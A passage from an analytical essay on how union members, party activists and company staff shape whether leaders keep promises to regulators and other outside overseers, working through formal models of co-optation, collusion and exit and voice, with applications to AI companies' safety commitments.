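# How internal constituencies affect whether organisations keep commitments made to outside overseers

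## The leader, the outside overseer and the people inside

Organisations make promises to outsiders. A bank might tell its regulator that it will hold more capital, or an artificial intelligence (AI) company might tell the public that it will test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. The leader makes the promise, but other people have to carry it out, and they can act against the leader. Members can vote for somebody else, skilled staff can resign, and anyone with access to the files can show a journalist what happened. Whether the organisation keeps its word therefore depends on the leader, the outside overseer and the people inside whose support the leader needs.

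The American sociologist Philip Selznick, writing in the 1940s, treated this dependence on insiders as a general feature of organisations. As Betz (1964) reconstructs the argument in *Philip Selznick*, leaders control money and posts, which on paper they allocate purely for the organisation's purposes. In practice they use some of them to win support by making concessions and commitments to particular groups, because control and consent cannot be separated in a stable organisation. A promise to an outsider can reduce or increase that support, depending on who is inside the organisation.

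### The terms, with a union contract as the example

Suppose a union president negotiates a three-year contract with an employer. The employer offers a pay rise, and the president agrees that the union will not strike while the contract runs. The deal takes effect only if the members vote to ratify it.

In this case, the employer is the *outside overseer*, a party outside an organisation's management that monitors it or can hold it to a promise. Overseers are more often regulators, investors, trusts or independent evaluators, but an employer that can go to court or arbitration over a forbidden strike also qualifies. The no-strike clause is a *concession*, something a leader gives up to an outside party, usually in return for money, access or peace. The union's members are an *internal constituency*, a group inside the organisation whose support the leader needs. In other organisations, this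 group might be founders, employees or party activists. Most of the union's members are also *rank and file*, people who hold no leadership post.

Members who dislike the contract can leave the union or fight the deal from within, by voting no or backing a rival at the next election. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *exit* and *voice*. An *audience cost* is the support a leader loses at home for making a promise or threat and then backing down. It is narrower than general anger at a bad deal. If the president had sworn at a rally never to sign away the right to strike, some members who could live with the clause itself would still punish the reversal.

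The employer might also try to bypass the members. It could offer the president a seat on a joint committee, hoping for a friendlier negotiator next time. This is *co-optation*, winning a potential opponent's cooperation by giving it a share of benefits or positions. Or it could privately pay the president to recommend a poor contract. This is *collusion*, a side deal between two parties that harms a third whom one of them has a duty to serve. The president's money is a *side payment*, which means money, equity, promotion or a favour given to secure someone's silence or cooperation. People usually hide collusion because it harms someone, whereas co-optation can happen openly and may even leave the members better off.

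Finally, the union might ratify the clause while its local branches keep stopping work whenever they like. This is *decoupling*, which means adopting a policy on paper without changing practice. Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain that organisations adopt formal structures that match what society expects of them because doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the structures improve the work.

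### Selznick on real and apparent power

Selznick developed the concept of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government set up the agency in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. Existing institutions there could help or obstruct the agency, and it brought them into the organisation. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert "threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz).

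He distinguished two forms of co-optation. In informal co-optation, an organisation adjusts to pressure from specific centres of power by giving them a real say in decisions, usually without announcing it. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy, or a channel to the public it administers, hands out visible seats and shares responsibility for decisions but keeps the power to make them. The Authority informally co-opted the region's agricultural colleges and the farm lobby allied with them. They gained real influence over its farm programme, and from there over matters well outside farming, such as how much land around the reservoirs would stay in public hands. The Authority co-opted ordinary farmers formally, through local associations and committees.

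Anyone who receives a promise from an organisation has to work out whether it offers real power or only a seat without a vote. An outside overseer who has a seat but no vote shares the blame when things go wrong but cannot prevent it. Giving outsiders real power also has a drawback, as the reservoir land suggests, because they have interests of their own. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested this on five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found support for the claim that outside partners can tilt an organisation towards its more advantaged clients. Such data show who did better but not the bargaining behind the results.

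Holdo disputes the usual assumption that apparent power is worth nothing. Elites gain power partly through their dealings with groups that look powerless, because those groups can give them a sense of legitimacy and therefore more freedom to pursue their plans. Even a purely self-interested elite may therefore prefer real cooperation to a sham. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that leaders can have a reason to share power but not how often they act on it. It also seems to hold only if a participant can walk out and an audience would notice.

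Later scholars have treated co-optation as an explicit exchange. *Trading privileges for support* (Kruck and Zangl, 2019) draws on studies of autocracies, democracies and colonial empires to build a theory of how emerging powers are co-opted in international institutions. In this account, the leader grants privileges in return for support, and the newcomer moves closer to the leadership while usually remaining subordinate. Both the privileges and the support vary. In 1996 the managers of large Russian oil and gas companies backed President Yeltsin's election campaign, a specific task, and received a material privilege, the chance to own the companies they ran. When the Chinese Communist Party opened its membership to private entrepreneurs in 2002, it gave their interests a better hearing and expected general loyalty in return. It is much easier to check whether someone has completed a specific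 task than whether they are generally loyal, and specific promises are likewise easier to check than general ones.

Kruck and Zangl also explain when such a bargain is likely. Both sides must expect to gain more than they lose, and the existing order must face a fundamental challenge, since otherwise its leaders have no reason to give anything away. The bargain is then more likely if a willing and able partner is available and the two can overcome resistance from third parties with an interest in the outcome. Union members who must ratify a contract are one such third party.

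Maguwu and Dayley (2019) describe how residents of Marange, a diamond district in Zimbabwe, dealt with leaders who had sided with a mining company. In June 2018 the residents planned a demonstration against the company over killings, beatings and land seizures. Three board members of their own movement tried to dissuade activists, and people later saw the three spending unusual amounts of money. The other organisers confined the board to policy and moved protest planning to an enlarged secretariat with coordinators from every village, but they did not denounce the three. The three kept their ceremonial roles. One gave the welcoming remarks at a commemoration that drew more than 6,500 people, and another travelled to a conference in South Africa. They could do little damage by December 2018, when the movement asked them to step down.

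Maguwu directs the organisation that supported the residents, so this is a participant's account, and the evidence of payment is circumstantial. Still, the organisers had in effect responded to a side payment with formal co-optation, which gives people prestige but no power. That autumn the members were preparing to remove their leaders, but a visiting observer would have seen them tolerating leaders who had sold them out.

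### Constituencies that oppose a promise and constituencies that want it kept

Some people inside an organisation dislike a promise and punish the leader for making it, while others want it kept and punish the leader for breaking it. The first group includes union members who think the no-strike clause is a surrender, and party activists who grow disaffected when their leader gives in to an autocrat. *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017) models the activists' case. We cannot predict much from internal pressure without knowing its direction.

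Opponents of a promise can act as soon as they hear of it, and if members must ratify it, they can act before it binds anyone. Supporters can punish a breach only after it happens, and only if they learn of it. Secrecy, side payments and contracts that forbid staff to speak therefore mainly weaken the supporters.

Strong internal opponents make a leader less willing to promise the overseer anything. If the overseer insists, they make decoupling attractive, where the leader adopts a commitment on paper to satisfy the overseer but leaves practice unchanged to satisfy the people inside. Strong internal supporters make a promise more credible from the start, because the leader's own staff would revolt if it were broken. They may also make a cautious leader slower to promise, since the leader could not quietly back out later. A short list of broken promises is therefore ambiguous evidence. Supporters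 may have held the leader to the commitments, or opponents may have kept the leader from promising much.

One AI company can contain both groups. Safety researchers may have joined because of the company's commitments, while other staff hold much of their wealth in its shares and stand to lose money if a commitment delays a product. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues that such employees have more power than their chief executives' fame suggests, because they are scarce. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, a number that had since grown, and standout researchers received packages of $5 million or more a year. Staff at AI companies had already used this power to press leaders to keep their promises.

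The commentary is weaker on which promises employees would defend. It holds that staff have less incentive than leaders to maximise the share price whatever the consequences, but packages of that size, where they include equity, give staff a large stake in the share price. It also counts as a success of employee power the case in which staff threatened to leave en masse and so brought back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Boards are meant to help hold chief executives to account, so the same threat can defeat oversight as well as enforce it. Brookings does concede that leaders control the training budgets, and that people who resign are replaced, often by others with similar ideas. Researchers may also become easier to replace, for instance if their work is automated, which would weaken a threat to leave.

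The two groups also change over time. Selznick observed that putting a policy into practice creates precedents, alliances and personal loyalties, which turn the organisation from a tool into something almost sacred that is hard to use merely as a means to an outside goal. In Betz's summary, a policy is built into an organisation's social structure when people there protect its official aims spontaneously. A company may publish a safety policy for appearances and hire a team to administer it, and a few years later that team is a constituency with careers and convictions attached to the policy. A constituency against keeping a promise can also grow if shares that were worth little when the company made the promise become worth a great deal.

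### What AI companies promise, and to whom

AI companies promise investors and trusts that they will pursue a stated mission, limit profits or leave certain decisions to an independent body. Charters and shareholder agreements contain these terms, and the other party can enforce them through votes, board appointments or, if the documents give it standing, a lawsuit. Companies promise governments that they will test models, report serious incidents and secure their systems. An authority can seek penalties or withdraw business if a statute or contract imposes the duty, but it can do little to enforce a voluntary pledge beyond using publicity and threatening legislation. Companies also promise independent evaluators access to models, often before release, and time to examine them. An evaluator can refuse to endorse a result, and it can publish its objections unless it has signed away the right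 to do so.

Companies promise the public that they will follow their own published safety policies, including any conditions under which they have said they would stop training or hold back a model. Customers, journalists and staff can punish a company for breaking that promise, and consumer-protection law may apply if the promise misled buyers.

Most of these remedies depend on information that only people inside the company have. An evaluator that relies on the company for fees or future access has a further difficulty. Maguwu and Dayley give the older example of the Fair Labor Association, a sweatshop labour watchdog that gets part of its funding from the companies it monitors.

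### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models describe each party's choices and payoffs mathematically. They can show that a result follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a leader refuses a profitable deal because activists would desert. They also expose conditions that a verbal argument can leave out, such as who moves first and who knows what. However, evidence from outside the model is needed to establish whether real activists care as much as assumed.

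Experiments directly test how people react to a leader who stands firm, concedes or goes back on a promise. Researchers randomly assign participants to read about, or play a game with, one of these leaders, then compare how they judge or punish the leader. Because assignment is random, differences in reactions can be attributed to the leader's behaviour. However, the stakes are usually small. Participants risk nothing by expressing disapproval in a survey, whereas an employee who reports a breach may lose their career.

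Field studies cover people whose jobs, pay or safety are at risk, in unions, factories, police forces and companies that misreport their accounts. Comparing firms in these studies is hard because those where staff speak up may differ in many other ways from those where they don't. Researchers also mostly learn about misconduct that somebody eventually exposed, so the data probably leave out the side payments that were most effective at keeping misconduct hidden.

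Research on AI companies has few cases to draw on and no random assignment. The evidence consists of charters, published policies and their revisions, court filings, resignation letters and press reports. These records can establish the sequence of what a company promised, who inside it objected, and what the company then did. A change of course soon after a staff protest suggests that the protest had an effect, but investors, regulators and competitors were often putting pressure on the company at the same time. Staff who accept a settlement and keep quiet also leave hardly any record.

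## A model of leaders who are offered a deal while their activists watch

Rulers in dictatorships often offer an opposition leader a post in government in return for staying quiet. Her activists make her worth such an offer, but they may desert her if she accepts it. The political scientist Grant Buckles built a formal model of this problem in *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control*. His *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (2017) sets out the model at greater length and tests it on African parties.

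A dictator is an example of an outside overseer, though an odd one, because he is outside the party, controls things its leader wants, and can punish her if she goes back to protesting. Many regulators and investors are in a similar position towards a company.

### The smallest offer a leader will accept

The basic model has two players, an incumbent ruler and an opposition leader. In each period the incumbent offers the leader x, a share of the money and influence he controls, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). She can refuse and fight, or accept and, as her concession, give up the fight and keep her supporters off the streets.

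The strength of the leader's activist base, φ, also runs from 0 to 1. Activists help a party endure repression, so a leader who fights keeps her position into the next period with probability φ. They abandon a leader who accepts a deal, so she keeps her position with probability 1 − φ. A leader who fights extracts z from the incumbent and loses c. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to her today.

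Suppose she fights in every period. She gains z − c now. With probability φ she is still there to fight again, and she values that next round at δ times its size. Her expected total is (z − c) + δφ(z − c) + (δφ)²(z − c) and so on, which adds up to (z − c)/(1 − δφ). By the same reasoning, accepting x in every period is worth x/(1 − δ(1 − φ)). The smallest offer she will accept makes the two totals equal:

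x = (z − c)(1 − δ(1 − φ)) / (1 − δφ)

A stronger base raises this price. It increases the numerator, because the leader needs compensation for the risk that a deal ends her career, and decreases the denominator, because she can keep fighting for longer.

When δ = 0.9 and z − c = 0.5, a leader with a weak base (φ = 0.2) will accept about 0.17. She requires 0.50 at φ = 0.5 and about 1.46 at φ = 0.8. The incumbent has only 1 to offer, so no deal is possible once φ exceeds about 0.70.

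Very weak parties don't do well either. A leader with no activists would accept an offer of 0.05, but the incumbent has little reason to make one, and Buckles argues that a party needs a significant grassroots membership before it receives an offer. Activists therefore help their leader up to a point, since they are the reason she gets an offer. Past that point, they can force her into a damaging fight when she would have done about as well by negotiating.

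The same assumptions determine how long a deal lasts. A leader who survives each period of a deal with probability 1 − φ keeps it going for 1/φ periods on average, which is five periods at φ = 0.2 and about 1.4 at φ = 0.7. The incumbent therefore pays the second leader almost six times as much per period for a promise that lasts less than a third as long. In this model, she keeps her promise until she loses her position.

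### A rival inside the party

In the basic model, the leader controls the party, and activists who dislike what she does can only leave. Many parties have other senior figures, though, so Buckles adds a rival who shares the activists' views and can try to unseat a leader who has taken a deal. Challenging her lowers his payoff by q and succeeds with probability φ. If he wins, he fights the incumbent from then on. The possibility of a challenge gives activists a reason to stay and use their voice.

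This ought to make the leader more careful. However, the rival may decide that a challenge isn't worth it, and then she is safer than she would be without him. The activists have stayed in the party because there is somebody better to support, and he does nothing. Accepting x in every period is now worth x/(1 − δ), since nothing threatens her position, and the smallest acceptable offer falls to:

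x = (z − c)(1 − δ) / (1 − δφ)

At φ = 0.7 that is about 0.14, compared with 0.99 for a leader who has no rival.

If the rival's challenge succeeds, he takes over in the next period and fights for as long as he survives. With the same net gain from fighting as the leader, he values this prospect at δφ(z − c)/(1 − δφ). He challenges when that value exceeds q, which requires φ above about 0.74 if q = 1 and above about 0.32 if q = 0.2.

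When a rival is going to challenge the leader, her price rises. She collects x only if she beats the rival, which happens with probability 1 − φ, so Buckles divides the price for a party without a rival by 1 − φ. The table gives her price in each case, and the incumbent can't pay more than 1.

| Strength of activist base (φ) | No rival | Rival, challenge costs 1 | Rival, challenge costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
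| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.46 | 7.32 | 7.32 |

Divided leadership therefore lowers the smallest offer a leader will accept to collude when the base is too weak, or the cost of a challenge too high, for the rival to mount one. It raises that offer sharply once the base is strong enough for the rival to challenge. The base strength at which the effect reverses depends on the cost of a challenge. At φ = 0.5, a leader whose rival faces high costs will collude for 0.09, while one whose rival faces low costs demands everything the incumbent has.

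The incumbent may also refuse a deal whose terms he could meet, because if a rival is about to take over, the deal brings only a short peace before a long fight. Buckles's condition for making the offer reduces to (z − c)(1 − δ + δφ) ≤ (z + k)(1 − δ), where k is the incumbent's cost of fighting. If z + k is 1, this holds in the example only when φ is below about 0.11. Neither rival in the table would challenge a leader with so weak a base, so this incumbent never makes a deal when he expects a challenge.

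The deals in which the leader accepts little depend on activists staying in the party because a rival exists, even though he has no intention of acting. If they realised he would not act, they might leave, and the leader would again demand as much as in the "no rival" column. The result therefore needs activists who are either hopeful or slow to learn, which seems plausible for a year or two after a deal but less so after ten.

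### What happened in African opposition parties

In Togo, President Faure Gnassingbé, whose family had ruled for nearly half a century, won the 2010 election amid claims of rigging. Gilchrist Olympio, the longtime leader of the largest opposition party, the Union of Forces for Change, then agreed to a deal that gave his party several cabinet posts. Thousands of party members marched against him with signs reading "Down with the Traitors". Leaders of the other main opposition group publicly rejected the government's approaches.

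Olympio's members reacted just as Buckles assumes, but Olympio's own decision is harder to fit to the model. He accepted the deal even though he had activists who could fill the streets. The government may have offered enough to make up for the revolt he expected, or he may have misjudged his members. The case shows how much a deal can hurt a leader, but not whether leaders usually foresee the harm.

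Cameroon's two largest opposition parties responded differently to the same president, Paul Biya. The Social Democratic Front staged large protests from the early 1990s and turned down significant cabinet posts. The National Union for Democracy and Progress repeatedly stayed out of presidential elections and supported Biya's campaigns, but it also expelled some secondary leaders for taking government posts that undermined the party's strategy. Members may object to who made a deal as well as to its terms.

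Buckles also points to South Africa and Tunisia, where conflicts inside unions aligned with the state led to waves of strikes and protests against the government. The governments had an understanding with the unions' leaders, but it did not bind everyone in the unions.

For a broader test, Buckles collected data on opposition parties with seats in the legislatures of African non-democracies between 1990 and 2014. Parties held cabinet posts in 296 of 1,741 party-years (17%), where a party-year is one party observed for one year. Outsiders can't tell whether a party without a post refused an offer or never received one. Buckles therefore used a statistical method that estimates the chance of an offer and the chance of acceptance separately. It works only if he is right about which factors affect the offer and which affect acceptance.

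The results fit the model. Parties with a strong organisation were around 10% less likely to accept. Parties with senior posts below the leader but no strong organisation were about 10% more likely to accept. When a party had both, the senior posts instead made acceptance less likely.

I would put much more weight on the claim that organised parties refuse deals than on the claim about rivals. The effect of organisation is statistically significant, and it grows when Buckles measures division by recent defections of senior figures instead of by formal posts. When he uses formal posts, the reversal reaches only the weakest conventional level of significance, and the standard error printed beside it is too large even for that, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. When he uses defections, the reversal is indistinguishable from zero.

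The measures are crude too. Buckles counts a party as organised if reference directories list a street address for its headquarters, or a vaguer address along with a telephone number, email address or website. A party with a rich patron and no activists could meet this test. A cabinet seat should also help a party pay for an office, which would make organised parties look more willing to join governments. He found the opposite, so this bias can't explain his result.

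New leaders had almost no chance of accepting an offer, while established leaders were much more likely to accept. Buckles takes this as further evidence that leaders worry about losing their positions, since new leaders have had less time to secure theirs. He also found that parties protested less once they had cabinet posts, so leaders who took the deal generally delivered what the government wanted in return.

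### Cabinet posts that divide an opposition

Buckles's model treats each party separately, but a deal with one politician changes what the others expect. *Democratic Subversion* (Arriola, DeVaro and Meng, 2021) models an incumbent who faces two opposition politicians in an endless series of elections. Before each election, the two either unite behind one of them or run separately. The incumbent has at least an even chance of winning if they unite, and a better chance if they run separately. If he wins, he fills a vacant cabinet post with someone from his own party or with an opponent.

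If there were only one election, the incumbent would never appoint an opponent, because he has already won and would lose something by making the appointment. When elections are repeated, politicians look at what he did last time. If he gave the post to an opponent, the junior partner in a possible alliance has more reason to run alone, since she might win outright and could still get a post if she loses. The incumbent therefore gains from his reputation for generosity, even though he wins over none of his opponents' voters.

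Whether the appointment is worth making is a matter of arithmetic. Let each term in office be worth R, and let an outside appointment cost d. An incumbent who wins each election with probability p can expect to serve 1/(1 − p) terms, counting the present one. If p₁ is his chance against a divided opposition and p₀ his chance against a united one, appointing opponents pays when (R − d)/(1 − p₁) exceeds R/(1 − p₀), or:

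R > d(1 − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

If division raises the incumbent's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a term in office must be worth at least 2.5 times what he gives up by making the appointment. If it raises his chance only from 90% to 91%, a term must be worth ten times what he gives up. Strong incumbents have little to gain, so weaker ones are more likely to bring their opponents into government.

The cost d comes from the incumbent's own party, whose members expect those posts for themselves. Well-organised parties can veto appointments that take the posts away from them. In Senegal, senior figures in the ruling party blocked President Abdou Diouf's first offer to the opposition leader Abdoulaye Wade because they thought the post too powerful. The incumbent in Buckles's model answers to nobody, but a real one may have an internal constituency that limits what he can offer, just as the opposition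 leader has one that limits what she can accept.

Arriola and colleagues tested the argument on presidential elections in 35 African countries from 1990 to 2016. In 62% of cases, the incumbent had appointed at least one opponent to the cabinet. With all their controls included, such an appointment was associated with nearly two more candidates at the next election. In Cameroon, five opposition candidates ran against Biya in 1992, and he won only 40% of the vote. He then appointed eight opponents. In 2011, 22 opposition candidates ran, and the median candidate among them won less than 1%.

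Their figures also fit the prediction about weakness. A president re-elected with about 60% of the vote gave roughly a quarter of cabinet seats to opponents, while one re-elected with nearly 80% gave about 15%. These are associations in observational data, and an opposition that was already splintering could have been easier to recruit from. But the results hold among countries with weakly organised parties, where splintering would be most likely anyway.

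Buckles found something similar, with more acceptances where the ruling party held fewer seats, but he attributes it to the opposition leader's decision to accept, while Arriola and colleagues attribute it to the incumbent's decision to offer. Cabinet lists alone can't show which explanation is right, because every appointment requires both an offer and an acceptance. Arriola and colleagues assume in their model that a politician will accept any post offered, so they leave out the refusals that Buckles set out to explain. They do acknowledge that committed partisans can make acceptance politically damaging, and they find fewer such appointments under regimes that grew out of liberation wars, where party loyalties are strong.

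Wade's later career suggests another reason to accept, since a temporary deal can weaken the incumbent who offers it. He did enter the cabinet, used the experience to strengthen his position, and beat Diouf in the 2000 election. Suppose that one period in government doubled the leader's net payoff from each later round of fighting, from 0.5 to 1. At φ = 0.7 and with no rival, the smallest offer she would accept for that single period falls from 0.99 to about 0.62. She would be joining the government in order to fight it later. Her activists might forgive her if they believed that, but a leader who had sold out would tell them the same thing.

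### Who would play these parts in a company

Suppose a government offers an AI developer a large contract if the company drops a limit on how customers may use its models. The government is the incumbent, the contract is x, the chief executive is the opposition leader, and the activists are employees who joined because of limits like this one. Fighting might mean going to court or campaigning in public. Then z is the better terms the company could win, and c covers legal fees and lost business. The rival could be a co-founder, head of research or director with enough support to replace the chief executive.

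Most of this carries over reasonably well, but φ does not. In Buckles's model, φ sets both how much the activists help in a fight and how much they hurt after a deal. That makes sense for a poor party whose only resource is people willing to march. But a company can pay for a fight from its cash reserves, and the staff who would resign over a deal may have little effect on whether the company survives a lawsuit.

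If we separate the two, a rich company with few committed staff might survive each period of a fight with probability 0.9 and each period of a deal with probability 0.8. Its chief executive's price in the running example is then about 0.74, against 0.17 for a party leader whose members are equally unlikely to revolt. She holds out because her company is rich enough to keep fighting, but an observer could easily attribute her resistance to her employees.

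The model leaves out the rival's option to resign and start a competing company, taking colleagues with him. This may be easier for him than a boardroom fight, particularly if investors are keen to fund him, and it still punishes the chief executive. But it leaves her in charge of a company with fewer people who object to the deal, so she should face less opposition to her next concession.

The argument about divided oppositions has a counterpart among developers. Several developers might agree to refuse the same government demand, but if the government has a record of rewarding whichever company breaks ranks, each has a reason to stay out of the agreement and wait for its own offer. Employees at one company might hold their chief executive to the agreement and still see it collapse because another company accepted a deal.

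### Activists who calculate, approve or take money

The activists in Buckles's model react to a deal in a fixed way, whatever the consequences. Real employees may ask whether resigning would achieve anything, and some who threaten to leave will decide they can do more good by staying. Suppose the leader expects only half the reaction, so she survives a deal with probability 1 − φ/2. At φ = 0.8, the least she will accept falls from 1.46 to about 0.82, and a deal that was impossible becomes possible. Activists who understand this have an incentive to commit themselves in advance, for instance by signing a public letter that would be embarrassing to go back on.

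The model's activists also always dislike deals, which is reasonable for opponents of a dictator but wrong for safety researchers whose chief executive is negotiating with a safety regulator. The researchers may want her to accept, and may leave if she fights. In that case the two survival probabilities swap, which inverts the fraction in the first formula, and at φ = 0.8 she would accept an offer of about 0.17. Committed staff therefore make a chief executive almost impossible to win over when the demand is to weaken a safeguard, but would make her easy to persuade when the demand is to add one.

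Finally, nobody in the model can pay the activists. Suppose the leader could keep all of them loyal by spending w in each period of the deal. She would then need (z − c)(1 − δ)/(1 − δφ) for herself, about 0.18 at φ = 0.8, plus w. The incumbent can afford this for any w up to roughly 0.82, so he can buy a party that no one could buy through its leader alone, provided the money also reaches its members.

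Employees who own shares in their company can gain from a deal without anyone arranging it, since a large contract or investment can raise the share price. A chief executive can also choose whom to pay, since she needs to keep only the people whose departure would threaten her. Analysing this requires going beyond Buckles's model to ones in which staff can enforce a promise or accept money to overlook a breach.

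## Models in which staff enforce a promise or are paid to ignore a breach

Real employees, unlike the activists in Buckles's model, may defend a promise to an outside overseer or take money to ignore a breach. Economists and political scientists have mostly modelled these behaviours separately.

### Supporters who can bring a leader down

A would-be ruler needs captains to fight for him, and he can pay them only after he has won. By then he doesn't need most of them until the next battle, so they have reason to doubt that he will pay. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a strong leader needs a court or council where his supporters can judge him together. They will believe his promises if he would lose their support by breaking one.

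In Myerson's model, a ruler collects income R until a challenger defeats him. Challengers arrive at random at an average rate λ, each battle costs a captain c, and everyone discounts future income at a rate r. If the ruler wins a battle with probability p, his captains will fight for him only if each expects an income, for as long as he rules, of at least:

y = c(r + λ) / p

Better odds make captains cheaper, since each is more likely to survive in office and collect.

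Myerson works through a case with R = 90, r = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and c = 5. When two leaders with 30 captains each face one another, p is 0.5 and each captain needs 2.5. The winner pays out 75 of his 90 and keeps 15, so his position is worth 15/(r + λ − λp), or 100. If he stopped paying everyone, he would keep the full 90 until the next challenger arrived, which is worth 90/(r + λ), or 360. He would therefore cheat, and since the captains can work this out, none would join him.

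Myerson compares rulers whose supporters differ in their ability to respond. Giving the captains a way to hear about each other's treatment rescues the ruler.

| The ruler's supporters | What happens if he cheats one of them | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with him separately (absolute ruler) | Only that captain deserts | 12 |
| Meet in a weak court | Nobody fights for him in the next battle | 16 |
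| Meet in a strong court | A challenger removes him at once | 38 |

A strong court reduces the payoff from cheating from 360 to zero, so keeping the promise, which is worth 100, becomes the better choice. A leader seeking power therefore gains by making himself easier to remove. The weak court helps him much less, because if he cheats, he loses its help only when he next needs it. In the example, a ruler with a weak court and an even chance of winning each battle can't credibly promise his captains more than 40% of his income. If challengers came a quarter as often, the limit would be 25%.

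The captains also have a reason to complain honestly. A captain who is being paid expects future benefits worth 10, which he would lose if he toppled the ruler on a false charge. Once the ruler has cheated him, he no longer expects those benefits, so he loses nothing by complaining.

In Myerson's model, the ruler makes promises to his own supporters. Staff would protect a promise to a regulator in the same way only if they saw breaking it as a breach of faith with them, perhaps because they had relied on it when they took their jobs. This protection also depends on shared expectations, since each supporter wants to desert only if enough others will. Staff throughout a company could therefore privately object to a broken promise and still not revolt. A chief executive who negotiates with each of them alone, on terms they can't discuss, is in much the same position as Myerson's absolute ruler.

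### Junior managers who hold back effort

Myerson's captains have to act together, which is difficult. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009) describes a restraint that needs no coordination. In its model, a chief executive who is about to retire would like to take all the firm's cash with him, but he needs the effort of a younger manager who expects to succeed him. She works hard partly to learn the business she will run. If he plans to leave her a firm with nothing in it, she has little reason to work hard, and cash flow falls while he is still there to collect it.

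He therefore commits to leaving some capital behind. He will leave another dollar as long as the extra effort it draws from her brings him at least a dollar this year. This can happen only if capital and her learning are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable to the future firm.

The restraint also requires both the chief executive and the manager to matter to output. In the version of the model that Acharya and colleagues solve fully, the capital a short-sighted chief executive leaves in the long run depends on a power of (1 − a)aᵇ⁻¹, where a is his share of the work that generates cash and b describes how effort turns into cash. For one convenient choice of parameters (b = 2, with an exponent of 0.25 on capital), this capital is proportional to [a(1 − a)]². A chief executive who does 90% of the work then leaves only 13% as much capital as one who does half of it, because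 he hardly needs the manager. One who does 10% of the work also leaves 13% as much. He needs her badly, but what she learns now will be of little use once she has his job.

Data on the 1,500 large American companies in Standard & Poor's index suggest that the basic arrangement is common. Nearly 80% of new chief executives had been top executives at the same firm the year before, and top executives other than the chief executive were on average four years younger than the chief executive.

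Outside governance helps even when it is crude. Suppose shareholders can't judge any of the firm's decisions and can only threaten to seize its assets, recovering 40 cents per dollar. The chief executive can then raise 40 cents from them for every dollar he invests, since future chief executives will have to keep them satisfied too. Each dollar invested costs him only 60 cents, so he invests more. The manager also does some of the shareholders' checking, because her own future depends on whether the investment takes place. But if outsiders claim too much of the future income, they take away what she was working for.

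By analogy, a regulator that can fine a company but doesn't understand its safety tests might still make internal restraint more effective. This would work best for promises that protect the company's future, such as a commitment to spend on security. But if breaking a promise would make the company more valuable to the next generation of managers, they might work harder for a chief executive who broke it.

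The managers must also have something to lose by moving elsewhere. Acharya and colleagues point out that internal governance fails if employees are interchangeable across firms. An AI researcher whom every competitor wants to hire may therefore have little reason to protect her present employer's future, although her threat to leave carries more weight. In this model she applies pressure by working less, which is harder to detect than an open complaint and less likely to get her fired.

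### When members organise and when they stay silent

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, models Hirschman's two responses mathematically. A leader and the members of an organisation divide a total payoff of 1. If the members leave, they get q and the leader gets l. Because q + l is less than 1, both sides can do better if the members stay. Before the leader sets a policy, the members can give up some of their payoff to organise.

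The leader makes unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer of q, which is just enough to stop them leaving. Organised members can bargain, and if the two sides split the gains from staying together equally, the members get (1 + q − l)/2. Members therefore organise when doing so costs less than (1 − q − l)/2. The following figures show what happens when outside jobs improve or when the leader can replace people more easily.

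| Situation | Members' share if unorganised | Members' share if organised | Gain from organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides lose a lot from exit (q = 0.2, l = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Members have good outside jobs (q = 0.5, l = 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Leader can replace them easily (q = 0.2, l = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Good outside jobs give members more power once they have organised, but also give them less reason to organise, since the leader already has to treat them well. This resolves an old disagreement about whether the option to leave (exit) strengthens members' efforts to change things from within (voice) or replaces them. Members who are easy to replace have both less power once organised and less reason to organise.

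Loyalty also has mixed effects. It lowers q and lets the leader offer less if it makes staff reluctant to leave, but it can raise their share if it makes them more willing to bear the burden of organising. A safety researcher who would never abandon the mission may be loyal in either or both of these ways.

Leaders in the model always have a reason to make organising harder, but they may prefer to let people leave easily. If leaving is hard, a leader can offer people less, but they have more reason to organise. Gehlbach notes that dictators have often let dissidents emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home. A chief executive could likewise help critics find good jobs elsewhere while discouraging petitions.

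Nobody leaves in this model, because the leader knows exactly what it takes to keep them. A low resignation rate could therefore mean that the threat of exit is working. Gehlbach gets this result by assuming that all members are identical and that they organise whenever doing so benefits them as a group. Real employees disagree with one another, and each would rather let somebody else take the risk, so the model probably makes voice look easier than it is.

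### Leaders whom groups punish for undelivered promises

Members may also punish a leader for promising something that doesn't happen. *Cooperating Through Leaders* (Levine, Modica and Rustichini, 2022, revised February 2026) models two groups that can each cooperate or fight. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets more than 1 and the other gets less than 0 (for example, 2 and −1). Each group has a leader who shares its interests, and a common leader cares about the average of the two groups' payoffs.

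The leaders can only make promises. Each group follows whichever promise sounds best and punishes the leader it followed if the result falls short. A group leader who is punished loses P, and the common leader loses Q/2 for each group she disappoints.

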